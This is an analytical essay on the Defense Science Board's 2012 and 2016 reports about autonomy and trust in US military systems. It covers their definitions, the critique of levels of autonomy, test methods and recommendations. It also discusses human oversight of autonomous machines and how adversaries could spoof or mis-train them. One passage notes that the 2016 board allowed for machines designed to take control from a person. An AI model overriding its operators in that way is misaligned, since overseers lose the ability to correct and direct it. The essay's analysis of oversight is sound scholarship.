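# The Defense Science Board's 2012 and 2016 Reports on Autonomy and Trust in Military Systems

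## What the Defense Science Board was, and what it was asked about autonomy

The Defense Science Board (DSB) was a committee of outside experts that advised the US Department of Defense (DoD) on science and technology from 1956 until 2026. Two of its reports, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) and the *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), are about how far the US armed forces should delegate decisions to machines. In both, the board concluded that DoD was making too little use of autonomy, meaning roughly the delegation of decisions to a machine within set bounds, and that a lack of trust in the machines was among the main obstacles.

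Much of the technology in the reports is now dated. The members of the 2016 study thought that cars able to drive themselves on the freeway in good weather might be on the road in large numbers by 2017. The argument about trust has held up better, because commanders still have to work out what they need to know before relying on a machine. DoD now wants to produce large numbers of cheap, highly autonomous drones quickly, according to Defense One's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (February 2026).

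### The board and its end

The idea for the board came from the Hoover Commission, a review of government organization under former president Herbert Hoover. The commission recommended a standing committee of scientists who would regularly search new scientific knowledge for "radically new weapons systems". According to the Defense Science Board's official *History of the DSB*, the board first met on 20 September 1956 and received its charter on 31 December. Eighteen of the original 25 members sat ex officio, meaning because of another post they held, such as director of the National Science Foundation. The other seven came from the scientific community at large. That balance had reversed by 2010, when the first autonomy study was under way and the board had 32 members and seven more ex officio, according to FYI's *Defense Science Board to Review Basic Research* (2010). The Defense Science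 Board's sixtieth-anniversary booklet gives an authorized strength of 48 members and seven ex officio for 2016.

A senior DoD official set out questions for the board in a memo called the terms of reference, and the board formed a task force of its own members and other experts. The task force heard briefings, then delivered a written report with findings, recommendations and a suggested plan for carrying them out. The board was a federal advisory committee, a legal status for panels that advise US agencies, and its advice was not binding. Both autonomy reports carry a notice that their conclusions do not necessarily represent DoD's official position. A recommendation in either report therefore does not by itself show what DoD went on to do.

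Both reports went to the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, who then oversaw both research and weapons buying. On 1 February 2018, under a law passed for fiscal year 2017, DoD split that office into one for research and engineering and another for acquisition and sustainment. Several of the 2016 recommendations named a responsible official whose post disappeared within twenty months.

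Some of the outside experts had ties to the defense industry. Besides its two co-chairs, the 2012 task force had ten members, three of whom worked for Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems. Six of the 24 briefings it heard came from defense companies, and a seventh, on removing barriers to autonomous systems, came from the unmanned-vehicle industry's association. University researchers were also well represented. They included David Woods of Ohio State, whose work on how people and automation fail together appears throughout the bibliography. A competent panel would have been hard to assemble without industry ties, since many of the people who knew unmanned systems best were building them. The ties still matter, because the panel recommended greater use of the systems these companies make. Neither study's list of briefers includes an organization campaigning against autonomous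 weapons.

The DSB returned to autonomy at least once more, in its *DSB Final Report on Counter Autonomy*, which dealt with the autonomous systems of competitors and adversaries. On 29 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth approved the board's merger with the Defense Innovation Board, a younger panel that had drawn members from technology and finance. (DoD has also called itself the Department of War since 2025.) The department's announcement, *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026), presented the merger as a cure for "indecisive overlapping groups".

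The successor, the Science, Technology, and Innovation Board, has much the same legal structure. Under its *Charter* (2026), filed on 25 February, it only gives advice, works on specific written tasks, and reports through the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. It may have up to 40 members, and it lapses after two years unless DoD renews it. By late May the Department of War had announced 33 appointments. Three appointees, Michael Anastasio, Victoria Coleman and James Gosler, were members of the 2016 autonomy study.

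It is not yet clear whether the new board will take up autonomy. Its first assignments concerned a missile test range on Kwajalein Atoll and the way DoD delivers software. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) set aside three closed days in May for the test range alone. The Science, Technology and Innovation Board's home page lists recent subjects that include generative AI, cyber warfare and biotechnology, but no study specifically on autonomy. According to the Science, Technology and Innovation Board's *Current Efforts* page, one of its two permanent subcommittees has a broader task that includes new uses of space assets, cyber systems and electronic warfare. That task could easily include autonomy. Defense One also reported that the board's members include experts in "next-generation autonomy". Some of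 the board's work is classified, so the lack of a public study is only weak evidence that the board is not studying autonomy.

### What DoD asked

The terms of reference for the first study, dated 29 March 2010, started from the premise that "unprecedented, perhaps unimagined, degrees of autonomy" were within reach, and listed nine requests. Some were neutral questions about how ready the technology was, what special testing it would need, and what new vulnerabilities an adversary might exploit. Others assumed that DoD should use more autonomy. The Under Secretary wanted an analysis of "missed opportunities", a list of openings for "more aggressive application", and an account of the barriers DoD faced, including "failures of imagination". The task force was to deliver a roadmap for realizing the battlefield potential of autonomy as rapidly and efficiently as possible.

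The list did not include the question of where DoD might be delegating too much. The task force's finding that autonomy was underused came in response to a question more or less based on that assumption. The finding may still be right, but it deserves less weight than the specific observations under it, such as that some aircraft lacked proven functions that others already had.

The second request also favored wider use of autonomy. In November 2014 the Under Secretary asked the board to identify the problems in science, engineering and policy that DoD must solve "to facilitate greater operational use of autonomy across all warfighting domains". The new study was much larger, with more than fifty members, including both co-chairs of the 2012 task force, three of its ten members and one of its two senior advisers. Agreement between the two reports therefore partly reflects the views of the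 same people.

| | 2012 report | 2016 study |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned | 29 March 2010 | November 2014 |
| Information gathering ended | October 2011 | August 2015 |
| Board chair forwarded the report | 19 July 2012 | 10 June 2016 |
| Co-chairs | Robin Murphy, James Shields | Ruth David, Paul Nielsen |

The board released the 2016 study that August, and *Defense Science Board Recommends Strategies to Increase DoD Adoption of Autonomous Systems* (Hoffman, 2016) covered it on the 25th. The dates when the two groups stopped gathering information matter more than the dates on the reports' covers. The first task force stopped thirteen months before DoD issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012, and had also reported before the directive came out. The second group had the directive available from the start.

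Neither study was commissioned specifically to examine weapons. The members of the 2016 study wrote that the overwhelming majority of potential military uses were non-lethal, and they gave much of their attention to logistics, intelligence analysis, mine clearance and cyber defense. They made no specific policy recommendations on fully autonomous lethal systems for offensive operations, but under the heading of offensive mining they recommended that the Navy and the research agency DARPA try out a minefield made of "autonomous lethal" undersea vehicles. The analyst Micah Zenko overlooked this proposed experiment when he wrote, in *The Pentagon Plans for Autonomous Systems* on the day of the study's release, that it made no specific recommendations on such systems.

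### Two definitions of autonomy

Both groups agreed that autonomy is something people delegate, within bounds that people set. The 2012 task force noted that machines, like soldiers, are never fully autonomous. The 2016 study made nearly the same point and said it would sometimes refer to autonomous capabilities rather than autonomous systems. Both groups also included software that never moves anything, such as a planning tool, alongside vehicles. The 2016 study called the software autonomy "at rest" and the vehicles autonomy "in motion".

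The 2012 and 2016 reports define autonomy differently. The 2012 task force wrote that "a capability that is delegated to the machine is considered autonomous", even if the delegated action was merely automatic. It traced the engineering use of the word to the fly-ball governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulates the speed of a steam engine. Under the 2016 report's stricter definition, a system that follows prescriptive rules with no room for deviation is only automated. An autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to achieve a goal, using its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation.

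A drone that loses its radio link shows the difference between the 2012 and 2016 definitions. Suppose it has one instruction for this case, which is to climb to a set height, fly the stored route home and land if no signal arrives for a fixed number of seconds. This capability is autonomous by the 2012 definition, because an operator has handed the aircraft the decision to return. The Defense Science Board's 2012 report named automatic return to base on loss of communications as one of the proven autonomous capabilities that DoD was neglecting. By the 2016 definition, the same drone is arguably just automated, because it has one rule and no alternatives. If it instead had software that checked the remaining fuel, the weather and the known air defenses, worked out several plans, and chose between going home, circling until the signal returned and finishing the mission, it would be autonomous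 by either definition.

The word "arguably" is needed because the 2016 definition is hard to apply in practice. A third drone, between the other two, might always go home but calculate its own route around bad weather. It chooses among courses of action, but by a fixed procedure that its programmers wrote, and the definition does not specify how much choice is enough. The Defense Science Board also did not keep strictly to its own threshold in 2016. Its examples of commercial autonomy include the tools that card companies use to flag fraudulent payments within ten milliseconds. The study itself describes these tools as "automated", and they may or may not compose courses of action.

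The two reports' claims of underuse do not measure the same thing. The functions that the 2012 task force found neglected also included automated take-off and landing and navigation between waypoints, some of which could fall outside a strict reading of the 2016 definition. The 2016 complaint that most of DoD's unmanned vehicles were remotely operated rather than autonomous applies a stricter standard, so comparing the reports cannot show whether DoD had progressed or regressed in the four years between them. The 2012 task force would probably not have minded, because its members thought the military services were wasting time and money on definitions. They rejected the customary scale of "levels of autonomy" for the same reason.

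### Trust, oversight and testing

The drone also illustrates the other terms the two reports rely on, trustworthiness and trust. Trustworthiness is how far a machine actually performs competently, reliably and within its limits. For the drone, this means whether it gets home in high wind or when an enemy is feeding it false satellite positions. Trust is a person's attitude, in this case a commander's willingness to send the drone beyond radio range, relying on its return-home function. Either can exist without the other, so a commander may refuse to use a drone that would have come back every time, or may lose one by trusting a function that works only in calm weather.

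A human is in the loop when the machine must wait for a person's approval before it acts, and on the loop when the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. Both arrangements usually depend on communications. When the drone loses its link, nobody is in or on the loop until the link returns, so people have to delegate beforehand whatever the aircraft does in the meantime.

Test and evaluation (T&E) is DoD's formal process for checking a system, first during development and then under realistic conditions before fielding. It is the main official way to find out whether a system is trustworthy. If a drone follows one return rule, testers can try that rule in a range of weather conditions and be reasonably confident of the result. But a drone that makes its own plans may do things they never tested, and one that learns may change after testing. Members of the 2016 study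 acknowledged grappling with questions including how testing could help with systems that change every time someone uses them.

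## The 2012 report: replacing levels of autonomy

The US military had 54 unmanned systems deployed in 2001 and nearly 8,000 in 2011. According to the Defense Science Board, no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before DoD fielded it. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently needed surveillance and protection from roadside bombs, so DoD sent them prototypes, which troops often first learned to use in combat. Spare parts were often missing. Crews of the Predator, an armed surveillance drone, had no full simulator to train on. The Air Force took ten months to train a crew member for a job that the Army taught in three.

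Meanwhile, useful software went unused. Besides the flight functions already mentioned, such as automatic landing and return to base, the task force listed programs for detecting faults, managing communications, planning missions and preparing for contingencies. In its example, one soldier flew a small drone while another watched the raw video. With existing software on an ordinary laptop, a soldier could name a kind of object and an area to search, and the program would work out the flight path and flag what it found. A single part-time operator could then run several drones. The task force called much of this technology well proven, but for the planning and fault-detection software, the task force meant proven in laboratory and research settings, which is a weaker claim than proven in combat.

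The report is less clear about the role of trust in this diagnosis than later summaries suggest. In his cover letter, the board's chairman named poor design, uncoordinated research and hurried deployment as the key obstacles. The co-chairs' letter added a lack of trust among operators. In the body of the report, the task force used "lack of trust" to cover several difficulties, including commanders' inability to foresee how autonomy would affect a mission and operators' struggles with badly designed controls. It cited no survey of either group and recommended research into how to measure trust.

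The executive summary discusses these doubts under a heading about "misperceptions". But some of them look well founded, because the systems had skipped formal testing and the task force itself called many current designs brittle, meaning prone to fail in conditions their designers hadn't expected. It also wrote that more autonomous platforms had introduced new ways to fail, "which has been seen in friendly fire fatalities". One of the two works it cited for this is John Hawley and Anna Mares's study of Patriot, the Army's air-defense missile system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

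The task force did not describe these incidents, and Patriot is not an unmanned vehicle, since it has a crew on the ground. The cases also fit poorly with a diagnosis of too little trust, because the danger with such a system is that the crew relies on it when it has misidentified an aircraft. The task force did recognize this danger elsewhere by listing over-trust, along with mistrust, as a warning sign of bad design.

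### The case against levels

Many DoD offices were planning autonomy with scales of levels, most of them derived from work that the engineer Thomas Sheridan began in the 1970s. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published a well-known ten-level version in 2000, which MITRE's *Automation in Aviation* reproduces. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at the highest it decides everything and ignores the human. In between, it might suggest one option, act once a person approves, or act unless a person vetoes the action in time.

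The Defense Science Board's first objection was that a vehicle does not have a single level of autonomy. Midway through a surveillance drone's mission, software may be flying it between waypoints while an operator steers the camera by hand, a monitoring program automatically reroutes power around a fault, and the missile cannot fire until a person approves. These functions belong at very different points on the scale, and their positions can change during the mission. If the pilot takes the controls to land, flying drops to the bottom of the scale while fault monitoring stays near the top.

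The task force also objected to how planners used the scale. Sheridan had meant it to describe how a person and a machine were sharing work at a given moment. In the task force's account, DoD's roadmaps treated each level as a harder milestone than the last. A program that has to reach a certain level by a certain year gets credit for adding computer functions, whether or not the operator and machine together do the mission better. It gets no credit for a display that shows the operator what the aircraft is doing and why. DoD then needs more people to handle unforeseen events. The task force also thought that a series of milestones leading to full autonomy encouraged an "us versus the computer" attitude among commanders.

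The point about simultaneous functions is logically sound. The claim that levels lead to brittle designs and extra staff is harder to assess, because the task force did not compare programs that used levels with programs that did not. It also blamed wartime haste and a buying process built around hardware, and either could have produced the same designs. The task force still used the idea of levels in places. It described autonomy as a continuum from complete human control to high-level supervision, and its chapter on testing uses the phrase "as the level of autonomy increases".

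### Replies in defense of levels

One reply is to give each function its own level. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended a model that combines levels with stages, which are roughly taking in information, interpreting it, choosing what to do and doing it. The drone above would then have a level for each stage instead of a single number, which answers the objection about simultaneous functions. To answer the objection about change over time, designers would have to set new levels for each phase of the mission, which is much of what the task force wanted them to do.

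A second reply is that the degree of automation predicts how people perform. According to Wickens (2020), more automation helps as long as it works as expected, but performance suffers more when it fails. If so, a designer needs to know how much is automated to judge how badly a failure would affect performance. The 2012 task force accepted part of this argument. It warned that an operator busy with another task may be slow to diagnose a sudden fault, and cited a 1997 paper by David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who had studied intermediate levels of automation as a remedy.

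Two decades later, Kaber had become more doubtful. His paper on the "presumptive aspects" of such frameworks opened a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which EE World summarized in *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. Kaber still hoped to repair the frameworks with better descriptions of how people respond at each level. *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018) supported Kaber and called for richer models and more studies in the field. Jamieson and Skraaning thought the frameworks were beyond repair. They doubted that existing data on human performance could guide design in complex workplaces, and wrote that levels were suffering "a crisis of confidence" that Kaber's remedies could not resolve.

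Much therefore depends on whether findings from simpler tasks apply in settings like a drone control station, which the researchers have not settled. Wickens's argument does not support the roadmaps, because a finding that more automation makes failures more harmful gives little reason to treat each level as progress. But it does suggest that the task force went too far in advising DoD to abandon levels altogether.

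Giving up a shared scale also has a practical drawback. In *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, a study for the research organization CNA, Ilachinski (2017) agreed that the value of autonomy depends on the mission and the people involved, but called the lack of a common language among engineers, developers and program managers a major impediment to developing autonomous weapons.

### Three views and five trade-offs

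The Defense Science Board proposed replacing levels of autonomy with a reference framework in which designers look at a system in three ways. The first is by echelon, or position in the chain of command. At the lowest echelon, a pilot and a sensor operator handle the vehicle. Above them, a section leader plans and replans missions and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the whole situation and allocates resources. For each task at each echelon, designers decide whether a person does it, a computer does it, or they share it. The task force found that DoD had put most of its autonomy at the lowest echelon, although software could also help a commander assign dozens of aircraft to dozens of targets.

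The second view covers the mission from start to finish. Before takeoff, software can plan routes and set limits on what the vehicle may do later. During the mission, it can monitor for failed actions or changes that make the plan obsolete, and at the end it can sort the data and land the aircraft. According to the task force, DoD had mostly automated the routine middle of the mission.

The third view covers what a design gives up in return for its benefits. The task force named five trade-offs:

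| Trade-off | What designers balance | Benefit sought | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Optimal performance and resilience | More precise results in well-understood situations | The system becomes brittle |
| Plans | Efficiency and thoroughness | Balanced use of computing resources | The system is stuck with a wrong plan |
| Impact | Centralized and distributed action | Decisions at the right echelon | Coordination becomes costly |
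| Perspectives | Local and global views | A balance between area and detail | Too much data slows decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term and long-term goals | Trust, because risk management suits the goals and context | Collaboration breaks down |

A bulleted list in the report appears to swap the descriptions of impact and perspectives. The table uses the pairing from *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, in which Murphy and Shields (2012) presented the findings as co-chairs.

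In the plans trade-off, a drone can save computing time by assuming that enemy air defenses are where they were at takeoff. If a missile battery moves, the drone may keep following a route that is now dangerous, because it isn't checking for changes. A more thorough planner would keep checking, but would need more computation.

These trade-offs probably draw heavily on the work of David Woods, a member of the task force. He and Robert Hoffman published an article in 2011 on five trade-offs that limit how well people and machines work together, and the report lists it in its bibliography. The Defense Science Board called its framework a candidate for DoD to refine. It had used the framework to explain problems in existing systems but not to design a new one, and it noted that balancing the fitness trade-off would require a formal measure of brittleness. Without such measures, designers can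 use the framework to decide what to ask about a trade-off, but two teams might well give different answers about the same aircraft.

### The Predator figures

The task force illustrated the trade-offs with figures on drones, mostly the Predator. For the fitness trade-off, it wrote that planners had expected drones to fly 20 orbits, or combat air patrols, which keep drone coverage over an area around the clock for reconnaissance and finding targets. Demand then rose to 85 patrols with wider sensor coverage, and the task force wrote that it was "not uncommon" for 170 people to support one patrol. If every patrol needed that many, 20 would take 3,400 people and 85 would take 14,450. An appendix shows that the Air Force was actually flying 57 patrols, short of the 85 demanded, and aimed to reach 65 by 2013.

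For perspectives, the task force reported that growth in Predator data raised the number of analysts needed by 30%, yet only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. For responsibility, it suggested that DoD could avoid 30% of the Predator's operating costs by automating takeoff and landing. But its wording could also mean that automation would reduce, by an unstated amount, a group of costs that makes up 30% of the total.

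The Defense Science Board presented the figures as examples of unintended consequences but gave no source for them. Some may come from the briefings, which included one from Creech Air Force Base, the hub of the Air Force's drone operations. The figures also have other possible explanations. The Predator was largely a remotely piloted aircraft, so the 170 people may reflect the demands of expanding any complicated system quickly more than badly designed autonomy. The 5% share could mean that drones failed to deliver useful pictures, or it could be partly because soldiers need only a little of what a drone records.

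The task force recommended working toward having one person manage several aircraft, which would save staff, but it warned against comparing that person to an air traffic controller. When an airliner gets into trouble, its pilot deals with the problem while the controller keeps directing traffic. A drone has no pilot on board, so the person watching a screen of dots must suddenly fly an aircraft that may be damaged and in an unknown state. In one DARPA program, a single operator had controlled four aircraft under normal conditions, but programs of this kind had not explored what would happen after a serious failure.

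### Testing, software and training

DoD's testers usually repeated a scripted test, measured the response and compared it with a written specification. An autonomous system may reach the same goal in different ways, so the task force wanted testers to judge whether it achieved the mission within its limits. For this they would need models that predict the system's decisions, with an estimate of the uncertainty in each prediction. Safety rules at test ranges also made it hard to learn how well a vehicle made its own plans. Range staff kept unmanned vehicles to planned paths, and a vehicle that left its path could trigger a termination system that damaged or destroyed it.

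The task force asked the Under Secretary for research on five topics: defining test cases for systems whose responses vary, measuring trust, making the reasons for a system's decisions clearer to users, building realistic test environments, and simulation. It thought DoD should test systems continuously in the real world rather than try to prove that they behave correctly in every possible state, because hidden assumptions were more likely to cause trouble than the conditions testers had listed. In the DARPA races, which were trials of this kind, driverless cars failed a desert course, later completed one, and then moved on to city streets. The advice is sensible, but the task force did not specify how much evidence a commander should have before using a system in combat. Five years later, Ilachinski still considered DoD's testing practices "wholly inadequate" for systems that learn from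 experience.

The task force advised the services to buy autonomy software separately from the vehicle. The government would own the code, publish its interfaces and supply the software to whoever built the aircraft. Most of the existing software belonged to contractors, so DoD had to go back to the original company for each improvement. The recommendation is to the task force's credit, because its members had ties to the defense industry and it would have weakened an advantage that defense companies held. But it conflicts somewhat with other parts of the report. The task force criticized developers for treating autonomy as something to add later, regardless of sensors and processing power, and it complained that DoD bought vehicles and data processing separately. Published interfaces could solve part of this problem, but they can't make up for a lack of processing power on the aircraft.

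The 2012 report recommended developing training techniques that "explicitly build trust in autonomous systems". Crews would practice with their machines as teams. If a machine wasn't ready yet, they could start with a stand-in controlled by a person.

This kind of practice could also teach crews where a system fails, which ought to lower their trust under those conditions. But the recommendation mentions only building trust. The 2016 study dealt more directly with calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how trustworthy a system is.

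The task force also found little evidence that DoD was planning how to counter other countries' drones, though more than 50 countries had bought unmanned surveillance vehicles. It recommended intelligence assessments, war games in which the enemy's machines do not have to follow US rules of engagement, and teams that study American systems for weaknesses. It added that the best answer to an advanced enemy drone might not be a more advanced American one.

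### Supervision "at some level"

To calm fears of uncontrolled machines, the Defense Science Board wrote that "all autonomous systems are supervised by human operators at some level". The task force offered no evidence for this claim and hardly needed any, because it had defined autonomy as something people delegate. If setting limits in advance counts as supervision, every delegated task is supervised by definition.

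In the more usual sense, where a person watches and can step in, the statement does not fit some of the report's own examples. One is a covert surveillance vehicle that works independently for days or weeks while its operator attends to other missions. Another is a swarm of simple robots. The task force noted that no tools existed to predict whether the right behavior would emerge from such a swarm. A commander who worries about these systems probably knows that they have programmed limits. The worry is whether those limits will hold, which only evidence about the particular system can settle.

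The task force gave commanders more specific guidance on weapons. It considered it "essential" for DoD to keep a human in the loop for critical decisions such as weapons release. Another chapter, however, lists "overly restrictive rules of engagement" and legal issues around unmanned strikes among the United States' self-imposed vulnerabilities.

The report became public in early September 2012, and much of the coverage was about distrust. Goldsmith (2012), in *Defense Science Board on Autonomous Systems*, quoted journalist Spencer Ackerman's story about a "cloud of distrust and misunderstanding" over the Pentagon's robots. Smithsonian magazine's *Don’t Trust Robots?* also focused on distrust, while Erwin, in *Expert advice to Pentagon*, emphasized timidity and misconceptions within DoD. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* repeated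 the line about supervision and quoted the passage on brittle designs and friendly-fire deaths, but did not mention the proposal to abandon levels of autonomy.

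## The 2016 study: trust and trustworthiness

Where the 2012 task force had treated distrust as one obstacle among several, the Defense Science Board (2016) gave trust a chapter of its own, with calibration as the aim. The chapter's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Commanders will not use an autonomous system they don't trust, except on missions that nothing else can perform.
2. Too much trust and too little both lead people to misuse a system.
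3. A system's trustworthiness changes with its surroundings, with what an adversary does to it, and with what it learns.
4. Approving a design before fielding therefore cannot settle whether the system deserves trust on a later mission.
5. So people need to be able to see, while the system is running, whether it is inside its envelope of competence (the range of conditions in which it should work as designed), and DoD needs to keep evaluating it for as long as it is in use.

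The board offered no evidence for its claim about commanders, and commanders' use of prototypes in Iraq and Afghanistan gives some reason to doubt it. For some missions there, they had no good alternative to the prototypes, but urgency seems to outweigh distrust more often than the board's phrase "extreme cases" suggests.

The claim about misuse has better support. The Patriot shootings of 2003 illustrate the danger of relying too much on a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the opposite error aboard the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the output under extreme stress.

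The claim that trustworthiness changes is hard to dispute. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024) agree in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, and add that users' beliefs keep changing too.

### Six barriers

The board listed six barriers to well-placed trust. One is that machines may sense and reason differently from people. An image-recognition program might identify a truck from heat patterns that no analyst would use, so an analyst can't easily guess which pictures will fool it. Another is a machine's poor awareness of its own condition and surroundings. A drone can measure its battery level and, with the right sensors, detect ice on a wing. It is much harder to build one that detects a false position from satellite navigation, or conditions its designers never considered.

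The board grouped low observability, predictability, directability and auditability as a single barrier. Suppose a drone turns off its route. If the drone is observable, the operator can see its current state and what it is doing. If it is predictable, the operator had some warning of the turn. If it is directable, the operator can send it back, and if it is auditable, investigators can later read an unaltered record of why it turned.

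People and machines may also work toward different goals. The board linked many automation-related airliner accidents of the 1990s to this problem. A crew might be trying to stay on the glide slope, the descent path to the runway, while the flight computer was carrying out a go-around, a climb away from the runway to try again. A poor interface makes such conflicts harder to fix, for instance when an operator has only seconds to click through menus. The last barrier is learning, because when a system changes with experience, the tests it passed are no longer a reliable guide to its behavior.

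The board was inconsistent about directability. In discussing cyber attacks, it allowed for machines designed to take control from a person, for example to protect human safety or when orders contradict each other. It also presented on-the-loop supervision as a way for a person to let a system act outside its designed constraints when an opportunity arises. A commander might well want this, but the system would then be operating in conditions where no one has evidence that it works.

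The study's members thought trust was harder to establish in war than in business. A company can usually arrange a warehouse to suit its robots. It can also automate the easy parts of a job and leave the rest to people, but that division of work may be impossible where enemy fire or jamming keeps people out. Few commercial systems outside computer security face an intelligent opponent trying to make them fail.

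The adversary probably matters most. In 2016 the board listed return-to-base modes, which it had recommended in 2012, among the design features an adversary might exploit, presumably because anyone who can jam a drone's link can send it home. An adversary could also stage misleading events to "mis-train" a system that learns.

### Testing for the life of the system

DoD tested systems in fixed stages before fielding them, but the Defense Science Board wanted a continuous loop. Early experiments and doctrine would lead to requirements, design, testing, training, operations and maintenance, and experience in the field would shape the next version. Every step would include simulation and red teaming, in which an independent group looks for weaknesses as an enemy would.

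Since testers can't try every situation in the field, the board wanted them to simulate thousands of cases and measure how often the system meets the required standard. They would then run live trials at the extremes to check the simulation. For a drone that plans its own way home, testers might vary the wind, fuel, terrain and jamming on a computer, then fly the drone in a few of the worst combinations.

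The board warned that some DoD programs did not update their models when the design changed. Thousands of simulated successes would then prove little about the actual system. Simulation also covers only problems that someone thought to simulate. Red teams reduce this problem but can also miss things.

More unusually, the study proposed adding a second processor alongside the one in control, as engineers had done on Aegis. There, the second processor can run new software first, so that an operator sees what the software would do before it has any control over the ship. A second processor can also check commands and record inputs and decisions for later analysis, like an airliner's black box.

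Running the new software on a second processor is perhaps the study's most practical remedy, since it produces evidence from real operations at little risk. But the second processor only receives data about events that follow from the old software's choices, so if the new software would have turned the ship and the old software didn't, the test can't show what would have happened after the turn.

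The board suggested trying out tests for learning software in logistics. An expert who sees the stock on hand, an order and the program's delivery plan can quickly judge whether the plan is good. DoD could release the basic functions early and add others later, such as sending supplies ahead of bad weather before anyone asks for them. If an update behaved badly, staff would go back to the previous version. Logistics is therefore a sensible starting point, but what DoD can learn from it is limited, because combat seldom offers such clear measures of success and restoring earlier software cannot undo a missile strike.

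### Recommendations and projects

Eleven of the recommendations cover DoD-wide issues, including software design, cybersecurity, testing and defenses against other countries' autonomous systems. Ten are demonstration projects, and the remaining five are "stretch problems" for research, such as controlling swarms and planning air operations. The co-chairs considered the department-wide changes far more important than any single program.

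For governance, the board proposed an executive committee of senior officials from the services and defense agencies, like one DoD had used for stealth technology. It preferred this to a large dedicated office like the one DoD had created to counter roadside bombs, because such offices had struggled to hand their programs over to the services. For the workforce, it proposed sending military and civilian staff to work temporarily in technology companies, creating a career track for autonomy specialists, and paying them more to stay.

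The board also expected public resistance and thought DoD's directive on autonomous weapons would not reduce it. It wanted every autonomy program to have a plan for explaining its safety measures to the public, drawing on the Army's experience destroying chemical weapons.

The eight projects outside logistics would have cost roughly $1.1 billion, about half of it for managing the radio spectrum. Two of them fit the trust argument to very different degrees. When the Navy cleared mines, one underwater vehicle searched, people examined its data, and a crew inside the minefield then guided a second vehicle to destroy the mines. The board proposed spending $60 million a year for three years to do all of this in one trip, with the crew outside the minefield. The benefit is easy to see, and an operator would still confirm each identification, which is the decision that matters most.

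The other project, at $40 million, would give small Marine units a shared group of at least ten drones for surveillance, jamming and strikes. Marines would ask for help through an app or by voice, and the drones would divide the work among themselves. The board wrote that users would not have to monitor the drones' performance, because a squad under fire has no one to spare. Sparing them this task is realistic, but it leaves little room for the run-time checks in the trust chapter. The design still required communications when lethal force was involved.

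When the study came out, Peter Singer of the think tank New America told C4ISRNET, a defense technology news site, that people would probably accept autonomy sooner where civilian casualties were less likely, as in anti-submarine warfare. By that reasoning, the mine-clearance project would have been easier for people to accept.

### Can a system report its own limits?

Much of the argument depends on people being able to tell when a system is operating outside the conditions it can handle. But whatever causes a system to fail may also keep its monitor from detecting the failure. If an enemy feeds a drone false satellite navigation data and the drone accepts it, the drone will report that everything is normal while flying the wrong way.

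The board recommended redundancy, which in this case might mean checking the satellite position against an inertial sensor or a camera view of the ground. Such a monitor can be much simpler than the mission-planning software, and so easier to test. This is a good defense against known kinds of deception, but it gives less assurance against new ones.

Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, raise a deeper objection. People trust a rifle or a truck because it is predictable, but Roff and Danks argue that a truly autonomous weapon will not be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war. Soldiers would need the kind of trust they have in one another, which rests on understanding a comrade's values, beliefs and dispositions. Roff and Danks concluded that DoD's way of buying weapons and training people gave soldiers no way to develop such trust. In slides on the same subject, they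 concluded that, paradoxically, more autonomy means less trust, at least for near-future weapons.

Their objection is directly relevant to the 2016 study because systems that better meet the board's strict definition of autonomy may be harder to predict.

One reply is that trust in a machine does not require it to have values. According to a paper on trust in AI from RUSI, a British defense think tank, people can trust an AI by having certain expectations of its behavior, without attributing intentions or morality to it. A commander may not need to predict every turn a drone makes if there is good evidence that it will stay inside a set area and not fire without approval.

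This works well for a surveillance drone but less well for a weapon that chooses targets, since the weapon can stay within every geographic limit and still hit the wrong vehicle. In practice, Roff and Danks and the board disagree less than they seem to. Roff and Danks suggested specialist handlers, like those who work with military dogs, as well as training with the whole unit and a new development process. The board also wanted people and machines to rehearse together, and suggested giving each machine a training history that teammates could read like a service record.

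### No measure and no threshold

The study contains no measure of trust, so DoD could not have used it to tell whether a crew's trust was calibrated. It also does not specify how much evidence is enough to field a system. One project, for onboard processing of sensor data, has a numerical goal of a better than 90% chance that the transmitted data include the target. The board did not explain why 90% would be enough for a commander.

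No single threshold could suit both a supply program and a missile, but the board could have recommended who should set the threshold for each kind of mission. Measures of trust may also have to vary. In *Developing AI Trust*, written for military testers, Razin and Alexander (2024) argue that trust depends on the relationship and the context, so different groups need different tests.

DoD has since taken up the measurement problem. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DoD established a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023, and that an Army laboratory was then assigned to develop standards for measuring calibrated trust in AI-enabled weapons. The board had predicted that trust calibration "under defined conditions" would probably be available in the near term, but seven years later DoD was still commissioning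 the standards.

### Speed and calibration

The study's larger aim was faster adoption, which may conflict with calibrating trust. In discussing rapid purchasing, the Defense Science Board argued that time from concept to initial fielding should be the "primary performance metric". It also gave the proposed executive committee the jobs of ensuring that DoD fielded autonomous systems and ensuring an integrated approach to building trust. A committee with both jobs has a reason to treat a commander's doubts as too little trust, even when the doubts are correct.

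The best defense of the board's call for faster fielding is that slow fielding does not produce calibrated trust either. Early users find faults that testers miss. The board paired speed with red teams and new methods from DoD's independent test office, but it did not describe any test result that should stop a program.

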